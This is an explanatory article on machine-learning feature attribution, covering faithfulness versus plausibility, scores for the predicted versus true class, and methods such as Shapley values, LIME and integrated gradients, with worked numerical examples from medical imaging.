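# Feature attribution scores: faithfulness to the true label and to the model's prediction

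## What an attribution score can be faithful to

A feature attribution score measures how much one input contributed to the output of a machine learning model. The input may be a word, a region of pixels, a whole image or a document that a search system retrieved. Developers use these scores to find faults in their models, and scientists use them to look for patterns in data. The scores can also help explain an automated decision to the person it affects. Some scores track the model's prediction and others track the correct answer. The two kinds of score can have opposite signs for the same input.

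For example, a model might use a chest X-ray and a short clinical note to estimate whether a patient has lung cancer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the diagnoses of many past patients, and the parameters then stay fixed. Running the model on a new patient is an *inference*, which returns one probability for "cancer" and one for "no cancer". The class with the higher probability is the *prediction*. The *true label* is the answer recorded as correct in the data, whatever the model outputs. An *input source* is anything that receives its own score. Here, the input sources could be the whole X-ray and the whole note, or every word and every patch of pixels separately.

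### Four cases

Such a model can be right for a bad reason. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine training images from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre sees far more cancer, and it prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. The timestamp therefore predicts cancer, and the model may learn to use it. There are four cases, depending on whether the model bases its prediction on the timestamp and whether the prediction is correct.

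| | The model relied on lung tissue | The model relied on the timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction correct** | A tumour is visible and leads to "cancer" | The patient has cancer, but the timestamp leads to "cancer" |
| **Prediction wrong** | An old scar resembles a tumour and leads to "cancer" | A healthy patient had the scan at the cancer centre, and the timestamp leads to "cancer" |

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, call this grid the Reasonability Matrix. They built it for a model that classifies photographs of people by gender. In one example, the model classifies a man correctly, but its heat map highlights his bicycle. In another, the heat map highlights a man's beard, as it should, but the model misclassifies him. The bicycle case is harder to catch because it doesn't count as an error.

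The boundary between relevant and irrelevant inputs is a human judgement, and sometimes the model may have found something the human missed. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, split the four cases into eight, according to how far the pixels or words important to the model overlap with those a person had marked. They then showed a dermatologist the results of a melanoma classifier, sorted this way. Some correct "benign" answers rested on artefacts that occurred only in that dataset's benign photographs. After seeing how many answers had a basis outside the lesion, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." But they were intrigued when the model used both the lesion and the skin around it, because cancer cells can extend past the visible edge.

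This sorting is also circular. Both teams put predictions in the left or right column based on what the model had relied on, which they inferred from attribution heat maps. If a heat map is wrong about the model, the prediction is put in the wrong column.

### What accuracy leaves open

Accuracy determines the row of the table but not the column. The timestamp still predicts cancer in new images from the same two hospitals, so a model that depends on it may be as accurate as one that depends on lung tissue.

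Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found this problem in existing systems. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to a group of open-weight models. One medical language model that received only the text of the question got 55.3% right, while two systems that also received the X-ray got 47.9% and 46.6%. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, the text-only model got 91.8% right, but answering yes every time would have scored 100%.

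To test which systems used the image, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question fixed and swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label. Four systems changed between 48% and 60% of their previously correct answers. LLaVA-Med-7B, which answered yes to every question, changed none. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0%, but it changed nearly as many (13.6%) when the new X-ray had the same label as the old one, so its answers depended on the image but not on whether the finding was present.

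Choosing harder questions helps less than expected. For *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), clinicians chose 175 medical questions that they agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Most models still did much better than random guessing when the picture was removed.

A natural next step is to remove an input and compare accuracy before and after. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a panel of open models scored 62.63% on medical image questions with the full input and 53.96% with text alone. It is tempting to read the gap of 8.67 points as the share of answers that depended on the image. It is only a net figure. Following the notation of *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, let p₁₀ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly only with the image, and p₀₁ the share that it answers correctly only without it. Then

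accuracy with image − accuracy without image = p₁₀ − p₀₁.

For the model Hulu-Med 14B, p₁₀ was 8.7% and p₀₁ was 9.7%. Removing the image changed whether the answer was right on 18.4% of the questions, even though the image lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Three questions for one score

Suppose the patient in the earlier cancer example is healthy, and the note mentions decades of heavy smoking. The model gives cancer a probability of 0.3 from the X-ray alone and 0.8 from the X-ray and note together. How much did the note contribute?

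That depends on which of three things one wants to know:

- **What moved this prediction?** The note did. It added 0.5 to the probability of cancer and turned the prediction from "no cancer" to "cancer".
- **What made the prediction more or less accurate?** The note made it worse. The probability of the true class fell from 0.7 to 0.2.
- **Which inputs carry information about the label?** Smoking history does. Across many patients it helps to predict lung cancer, even though it misled the model about this one.

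A score's *target* is the quantity it divides among the inputs. A *prediction-based* score has a target that depends only on the model's output, such as the probability of the predicted class, so it needs no labels. A *label-based* score has a target that compares the output with the true label, such as accuracy or loss (a number that grows as the output gets further from the true label). Both targets differ from information about the label, which is a property of the data and exists whether or not a given model uses it.

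*ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on a real medical model that bear on all three. MedGemma-27B received a chest X-ray, the radiologist's written report and a yes-or-no question about a finding, in 44,786 trials. Swapping the X-ray for one from another study changed the answer in only 4.7% of trials when the report was included, against 17.1% when it was not. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, was 0.770 with the report alone and fell to 0.717 when the image was added. The image without the report gave 0.665, which is above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the image does carry information about the label.

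The same X-rays carried information about the label, but they had only a small effect on the predictions and reduced accuracy. The labels in this dataset come from the reports, so when the image moves an answer away from the report, the answer counts as wrong, even if a radiologist looking at the film would agree with it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the image misleads the model. The image's contribution is also hard to define because it depends on whether the report is present. The image raised balanced accuracy by 0.165 without the report and lowered it by 0.053 with it.

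The question about information has two versions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who may want to know whether a biomarker carries information about a disease on its own, or whether it adds any to the other measurements. The answers can differ widely, as they do for chest X-rays. In *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, Shahid and Iqbal (2026) built separate classifiers for different sets of inputs, including the clinical indication, a note of why the patient needs the scan. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Two X-ray images alone reached 0.694, which is 0.194 above chance. The indication alone reached 0.749 and everything together reached 0.780, so the images added only 0.031 to the indication.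 Here too the labels came from reports, so these numbers measure agreement with a report, not with the patient's actual condition.

Attribution methods address different questions. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) contrasts SHAP, a popular method from 2017 that explains how a particular model arrived at a particular prediction, with loss-based methods, which measure predictive power. Predictive power also differs from information about the label. The documentation of the software package *xplainfi* (2026) notes that loss-based scores measure reliance under a particular way of perturbing the inputs, so they are not general measures of statistical dependence. *Null importance* (2026) advises that nobody should interchange such methods or benchmark them against one another without knowing that they target the same notion of importance.

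The people who use the scores differ in the same way. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician who wants to rule out features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to drop features the model never uses. The developer needs to know only about the model. The regulator and the physician also need to know how the features relate to the label, as does a scientist studying, say, which genes play a part in a disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve all of these people. That seems right, and the X-ray figures above illustrate why.

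### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution score is *faithful to the model* when it reflects how the model's output depends on its inputs, and *plausible* when it agrees with what a person would find relevant. If the cancer model depends on the timestamp, a heat map that highlights the timestamp is faithful but implausible. One that highlights the lung instead is plausible but unfaithful, and it is more dangerous because it hides the model's reliance on the timestamp.

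The usual reference for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They took both terms from earlier work and objected that researchers kept conflating them. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge assumes the explanation gives the model's actual basis for the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on a false account, with legal consequences. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model was correct.

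Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, a rule many researchers still break. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model, since if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Tests should not rely on correct answers supplied by people either, because those answers reflect what the model *should* have done, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too.

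Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

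Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing that also contained a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the label. Some training methods penalised the model when its heat map highlighted areas outside the clothing. These methods improved the heat maps much more than the behaviour the maps were supposed to describe. The share of attribution on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything except the clothing masked out raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the heat maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that an uncorrected model's heat maps can be highly faithful because they show the coloured square.

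Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists the proxies' varying results as an open problem. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They see this as a sign that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" is an incomplete requirement unless it specifies which changes to the input count and which output matters. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

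### Two meanings of "ground truth"

The literature uses "ground truth" for both the true label and the inputs that a model is known to use, so these need separate names. The true label is the recorded answer to the model's task. A *known attribution* is a case that researchers have built so that they know in advance which inputs the model uses. Boggust and colleagues use the term "ground truth" for a third thing, the regions that people have marked as relevant. Agreement with these human annotations measures plausibility.

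All three can differ within one image. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and randomly reassigned the labels, so that nothing about the birds could predict the label. They then altered only the images with a positive label, in some runs by adding a watermark. In those runs, a model that labels nearly every new image correctly must be using the watermark. For a watermarked image, the true label is "positive" and the known attribution is the watermark, but a person asked to outline the relevant part of the photograph would outline the bird.

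## How a contribution is computed

An input's effect often depends on which other inputs the model receives, as the chest X-ray's did in *ModaLens*. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they combine an input's effects in these different cases into one score.

Suppose a model receives a text and an image, and the target is the probability of one class. The probability is 0.2 with neither source, 0.6 with the text only, 0.3 with the image only and 0.9 with both. These four numbers make up a *value function*, v(S), which gives the target's value when only the sources in the set S are present. Most models cannot run on an empty input, so a stand-in, such as a black image, usually replaces an absent source. Together the two sources raise the probability by 0.7, and the problem is to determine how much of that each contributed.

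### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one source, runs the model again and records the drop. If N is the set of all sources, the score of source i is

v(N) − v(N without i).

The text scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the image scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. When the missing part is a patch of an image, the method is usually called *occlusion*. It needs no access to the model's internals and requires d + 1 runs for d sources.

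The two scores add up to 0.9, which is 0.2 more than the total change. The text alone adds 0.4, the image alone adds 0.1, and having both adds a further 0.2. Removing either source also removes that further 0.2, so leave-one-out counts it twice. The opposite procedure, which adds each source to an empty input, gives 0.4 and 0.1 and omits the 0.2.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the scores are used. A hospital deciding whether to stop sending the image needs to know that the probability would fall by 0.3. The fact that the scores don't add up doesn't affect that decision.

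Redundant sources are a bigger problem for leave-one-out. Suppose the text and the image carry the same information, and the probability is 0.2 with neither and 0.9 with either or both. Leave-one-out then gives each source a score of 0. These scores are correct, since removing one source changes nothing, but a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores both, even though removing both would lower the probability by 0.7. Testing pairs of sources would catch this case, but three copies of the same information would require testing triples, and so on.

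### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are the sources, which are added one at a time. A source's contribution is the change in the target when that source is added, averaged over all possible orders.

Two sources can be added in two orders. If the text comes first, it adds 0.4 and the image then adds 0.3. If the image comes first, it adds 0.1 and the text then adds 0.6. The averages are 0.5 for the text and 0.2 for the image, which sum to 0.7. In the redundant case, whichever source comes first adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.35.

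For d sources, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

Shapley values have four properties:

- *Efficiency*: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), the total change.
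- *Symmetry*: two sources that always add the same amount get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a source that never adds anything gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

No other scoring method has all four properties. The first example shows why. Its total change splits into 0.4 that requires only the text, 0.1 that requires only the image and 0.2 that requires both. By dummy and efficiency, the text gets the 0.4 and the image gets the 0.1. By symmetry and efficiency, they split the 0.2 equally. Additivity then gives the text a score of 0.5 and the image a score of 0.2. Sarpong and Commey (2026), recounting Shapley's proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that any value function breaks into pieces of this kind. In the redundant example the shared piece is negative, so each source gets 0.7 for its own part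 and −0.35 as its half of the overlap.

Shapley's theorem guarantees unique values only for a given value function, however, and one model can have many value functions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several that researchers have used, which differ in how they fill in absent inputs. They can produce very different Shapley values, and the theorem doesn't determine which value function to use.

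The exact calculation needs the target's value for every subset of the d features, which is 2ᵈ values, or about a million for 20 features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to avoid computing them all. The first exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. For decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP can compute exact values quickly. The second works for any model and averages each feature's contribution over randomly drawn orders, which introduces some random error. Drawing more samples for the features whose contributions vary most seems to help when there are many features. In the paper's comparison, samplers of this kind converged fastest on a dataset with 280 features, but not on those with 10 and 79.

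### Local linear surrogates

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, approximates the model near one input with a simple formula. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts missing, and run the model on each copy.
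3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which parts are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not, to minimise

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the model's output on the altered copy, π(z) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula short, for instance by allowing only ten non-zero coefficients. LIME explains one class at a time.

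In the text and image example, suppose the full input has weight 1, each input with one source has weight 1/2 and the empty input has weight 1/4. With no penalty, the best fit gives the text 0.53 and the image 0.23. These sum to 0.77 instead of 0.7 because no linear formula can match all four probabilities. Equal weights would give 0.5 and 0.2, so the scores depend partly on how "near" is defined.

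KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works for any model, uses weights that make the coefficients exactly equal to the Shapley values when the formula is fitted to all the subsets. It forces the formula to match the model exactly on the full and empty inputs, and it gives every other set of s sources the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. In practice, the program samples some of the subsets, so the coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values.

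LIME runs the model once for each altered copy. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining each prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new data, but LIME's explanation of one of its predictions highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers.

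There may also be no faithful linear formula if the model's output is highly non-linear even close to the input. The choice of parts limits what the formula can explain too. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of present and absent patches will express that. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

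### Gradients and integrated gradients

Most neural networks allow a method that takes less computation. It uses the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this rate for every input. Multiplying each rate by the input's value gives a score called gradient × input.

Gradients can understate a feature's contribution when the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x's attribution is zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

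Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a *baseline* input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

The variable α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the levelling-off example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the full change in the output. With several inputs, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up every small change along a path gives the total change.

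To apply this to the text and image, let t and m run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and suppose the probability in between is 0.2 + 0.4t + 0.1m + 0.2tm, which matches all four probabilities. With both sources fully present, the gradient is 0.6 for the text and 0.3 for the image, the same as leave-one-out. Along the straight line t = m = α, the text's gradient is 0.4 + 0.2α and the image's is 0.1 + 0.2α. These average 0.5 and 0.2, which are the Shapley values. The same matches hold in the redundant example, where the gradient at the full input is 0 for both sources and integrated gradients give 0.35 each.

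The two methods agree here because that formula is linear in each source separately. A real network can be far from linear between "absent" and "present". Sundararajan and colleagues compare the methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to it. Shapley's rule gives each input 1/2, because the output rises only when the second of the two is added, whichever that is. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

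The paper that introduced integrated gradients argued that it was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of properties that single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

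The practical advantage of integrated gradients over Shapley values is speed. Integrated gradients typically take 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however many inputs there are, while adding the pixels of a 100 × 100 image in just one Shapley order takes 10,000 model runs. But integrated gradients need a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees.

| Method | Needs | Cost for d sources | Text and image in the first example | Two redundant sources |
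|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Model outputs | d + 1 runs | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | Model outputs | 2ᵈ runs if exact, fewer with sampling | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| LIME, with the weights above | Model outputs | One run per altered copy, often thousands | 0.53 and 0.23 | 0.23 and 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, with a formula linear in each source | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.35 and 0.35 |

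There are dozens of other methods. In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey sort them into four families: Shapley methods, path methods such as integrated gradients, methods based on a single backward pass, and methods that alter the input, including occlusion and LIME. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a single-pass method, divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant until it reaches the input. Grad-CAM, also a single-pass method, produces a coarse heat map from a late layer of an image network, and its values don't sum to the output.

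The survey's main argument is that every method depends on choices that its users often leave unstated, such as the baseline or the path. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) give 1/2 to each input. With the baseline (1, 0), they give 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. Both results are correct for their baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This seems right, and it rules out many of the comparisons people make.

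### From features to sources

A text may have hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) and an image thousands of pixels, but the user may want a single score for each of these two sources. One way to get it is to score every feature and add up the scores within each source. Another is to treat each source as a single player, so that all its features are added and removed together.

Adding up the Shapley values of a text's tokens can give a very different result from scoring the whole text as one feature. Suppose a text has 99 tokens, the image counts as one feature, and the probability rises by 0.6 only if all 100 features are present. If the tokens are scored separately, each feature gets 0.006, so the text's total is 0.594 and the image gets 0.006. If the whole text is one feature, the text and the image each get 0.3. The text's total in the first case depends on how finely the text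 is divided. Merging the tokens into 9 phrases would lower it to 0.54 without any change to the model.

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) apply the Shapley formula to groups of features instead of single features. They prove that a group's score equals the sum of its features' scores if the groups are statistically independent and the model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each group. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows that two-way interactions between groups cancel out of the difference between the group's score and that sum, while interactions among three or more features can leave a remainder. That is why the example above needed a large joint effect.

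Jullum and colleagues also ran simulations with ten features in three or five groups. In linear models, correlation between features made a difference, but adding products of two features from different groups did not. They also report a large gap in another case, where non-linear interactions linked pairs of independent features. This is puzzling, because the Shapley formula splits any effect of just two features between them the same way under both procedures when features are independent. Sampling error may explain the gap, since they estimated the values from 1,000 random draws.

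Treating sources as players also takes far less computation. With 50 features in 5 groups, the number of terms in each Shapley sum falls from 2⁴⁹ to 2⁴. However, the result is less detailed, since a single score for a text cannot show which sentence mattered.

Integrated gradients avoid the discrepancy. All the features move along the line together, so the token scores add up to exactly the score that the whole text would get as one unit. The result still depends on size, however. In the 100-feature example, the text gets a score of 0.594 if the output is proportional to the product of all the features.

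The total also depends on how the scores are added. If two tokens score +0.3 and −0.2, their signed total is 0.1 and their absolute total is 0.5. The signed total is the text's net effect, while the absolute total also counts effects that cancel out. Some methods divide the total by size. XRAI, for example, adds up the integrated gradients in each region of an image and divides by the region's area, which favours small regions with strong attributions over large regions with weak ones.

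### Attention weights

Many language models compute *attention weights*, which look like ready-made attribution scores. Most of these models are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens. The attention weights set the proportions of the mix. They are never negative, and they sum to 1.

A token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and its vector. The mix is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …, where a₁ is the weight on the first token and u₁ is a vector that the model computes from it. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.9 but its vector has no effect on the class score, while the second has a weight of 0.1 and a vector that would raise the score by 5 at full weight. The first token adds nothing and the second adds 0.5. If the two vectors were identical, swapping the weights would not change the output. Experiments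 that Sarpong and Commey review found that quite different attention weights could also produce nearly the same prediction in trained models.

Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of several tokens, so attention to a position is not attention to the original word there. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing by multiplying the weights through all the layers, but it leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply. Relevance propagation for transformers includes these vectors by passing the class score backwards through the whole network.

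### Scores that add up

It is useful for scores to sum to the model's output, but scores that do can still be wrong. In the first example, 0 for the text and 0.7 for the image add up to the output, but the text's score is badly wrong. Almost any set of scores can also be adjusted afterwards to add up. Chen and colleagues describe a standard adjustment that divides the gap between the sum and the output equally among the inputs. This moves estimates of Shapley values closer to the true values, but it would also make random numbers add up.

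Even a correctly computed score can be a poor guide to the model's behaviour near the input. With one feature and one baseline, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), regardless of the outputs in between. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 0.7 at the input, the score is 0.7. The output might still be rising at the input, or it might have peaked earlier and be falling, in which case increasing the feature would lower the output. If the output is the same at both ends, the score is zero, though the slope at the input could be steep.

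In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means that when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. If the possible models include moderately complex neural networks, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at deciding between two possibilities, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input.

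The guarantee fails in the worst case over all models that could have produced the scores. For simpler models, such as linear ones, the scores do identify the behaviour. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and researchers interpret scores in ways the theorem shows can be wrong. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

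Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, one can test whether a prediction is sensitive to a watermark by varying the watermark and observing the output. For very small changes, the plain gradient is more reliable than SHAP or integrated gradients, although it fails in the levelling-off example. The gradient describes small changes around the input, while integrated gradients divide up the difference in output from a baseline that may be far away.

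## Explaining the predicted class or the true class

A classifier computes a separate score for each class, so each class can have its own attribution for the same input. When a prediction is wrong, the attributions for the predicted class and the true class can rank the same sources in opposite orders.

Suppose a model chooses between "cat", "dog" and "fox" from two input sources, A and B. Its raw score for a class is a *logit*, and it predicts the class with the highest one. All three logits are 0 when both sources are absent, and each source adds a fixed amount:

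| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Dog minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A adds | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Source B adds | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model predicts "dog", but the true label is "cat". Leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the scores in the table because the contributions are additive.

The dog column explains the predicted class. Both sources raised its logit, B more than A. The cat column explains the true class, for which A supplied all the evidence. The last column explains why the model preferred "dog" to "cat". A's score is negative there because A raised the cat logit more than the dog logit.

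A developer who wants to fix the error needs the last column, because the dog column alone makes both sources seem responsible for it. Removing B would make the model correctly predict "cat" (2 to 1), while removing A would leave the prediction as "dog", by a wider margin (1.5 to 0).

A fourth possible target is the whole distribution over classes, which requires probabilities instead of logits.

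### Logits and probabilities

Most classifiers turn the logits z into probabilities p with the *softmax* function:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k)),

where the sum runs over all the classes. In the example, "cat" gets 0.36, "dog" 0.59 and "fox" 0.05. With neither source, each class gets 1/3.

The Shapley values for the probability of "dog" are −0.09 for A and 0.35 for B. So A counts in favour of "dog" if the target is the logit and against it if the target is the probability. Both scores are correct, because A raised the dog logit but raised the cat logit more, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Anyone who reports an explanation of the predicted class should therefore state whether they used the logit or the probability.

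Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the exact relation for Grad-CAM and similar heat maps. Let H(c) be the heat map for the logit of class c, before the usual step of discarding negative values. The heat map for the probability of class c is then

p(c) × Σ p(k) × [ H(c) − H(k) ],

where the sum runs over every other class k. A probability target therefore compares the class with all its rivals, and the likeliest rivals count most. The same rule holds for gradient × input. In the example it gives A a score of 0.59 × [0.36 × (1 − 2) + 0.05 × (1 − 0)] = −0.18 for "dog".

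One of Cai's photographs contains both a tiger cat and a boxer dog. Grad-CAM highlighted both animals when the target was the logit for "tiger cat", but only the cat when the target was the probability. Using the probability fails when the model is nearly certain, because p(k) is then close to 0 for every other class and the whole heat map fades. This happened with a picture of an axolotl that the network identified with probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵.

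Cai's remedy is to explain the sum of the logit and the log probability. This restored the axolotl's heat map, but in the cat and dog example it would give A a score of +0.69 for "dog", changing the sign back. It also mixes two targets, and a reader can't tell from the result how much came from each.

*Why Not Other Classes* had already proposed explaining the softmax output to compare classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented the idea with some corrections and got good results with vision transformers too. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the gap between logit and probability attributions shrinks as the number of classes grows. The gap can still be large for a single image, since Cai's network had 1,000 classes.

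With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. When the prediction is wrong, the scores for the predicted class and the true class therefore differ only in sign. With three or more classes, a source can raise both probabilities while lowering those of the other classes.

### One class against another

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) draws on philosophy and social science to argue that people usually ask "why P rather than Q?", though they often leave Q unstated. P is called the *fact* and Q the *foil*. A full explanation of why a bird is a crow might mention its beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, but explaining why it is a crow rather than a magpie requires only the features that differ between the two.

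Most of the methods in the previous section can produce a contrastive score without modification. Shapley values and integrated gradients are additive, so the score for "dog minus cat" is the dog score minus the cat score. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) instead keeps only the part of the network's internal representation that separates the fact from the foil, then measures which inputs affect that part.

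Different pairs of scores can give the same difference. A's score of −1 could come from 1 − 2, as here, or from −1 − 0, in which case A would be evidence against "dog" and irrelevant to "cat". Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, report both terms of the difference. They extract ten visual concepts per class from a late layer of an image network, then use integrated gradients to divide the difference between two logits among the concepts.

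The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several concepts strongly raised the logits for both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled out. One concept that mattered considerably for "beagle" did little to separate the two breeds, and another, taken from the beagle images, favoured "foxhound". The network distinguishes beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks more easily, and more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle" in that comparison.

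Visser and colleagues also removed the top concepts for 202 pairs of classes, which changed the difference between the two classes' logits more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary single-class scores was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. They advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because the concepts reconstruct the network's activity only approximately.

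Some methods barely respond to the choice of class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made heat maps for the two highest-scoring classes of each image and compared the top 5% of pixels in each map. They tested five Grad-CAM-family methods on four networks and two datasets. For most methods, they could not show that the median overlap was below half.

Some overlap between the maps for different classes is legitimate, since the evidence for two breeds of terrier lies in the same dog. But Williamson and colleagues found near-identical maps even for unrelated classes. A method with this problem gives nearly the same map for the predicted class as for the true one. Their own method removes the part of a class's gradient that is shared with the classes the model most often confuses with that class. The resulting maps overlapped less, and in most settings hiding the pixels they highlighted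 lowered the model's confidence about as much as hiding those highlighted by the older methods.

### Label leakage

A long text has too many words for anyone to read every score, so people usually look at only the top few. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show how this can mislead. They call a method *class-dependent* if its scores change with the class being explained, as with SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. If that class is the true one, evidence against it gets a low score, and people who look only at the top scores miss it. The top-scoring inputs can then predict the label better than the full input does, which Jethani and colleagues call *label leakage*.

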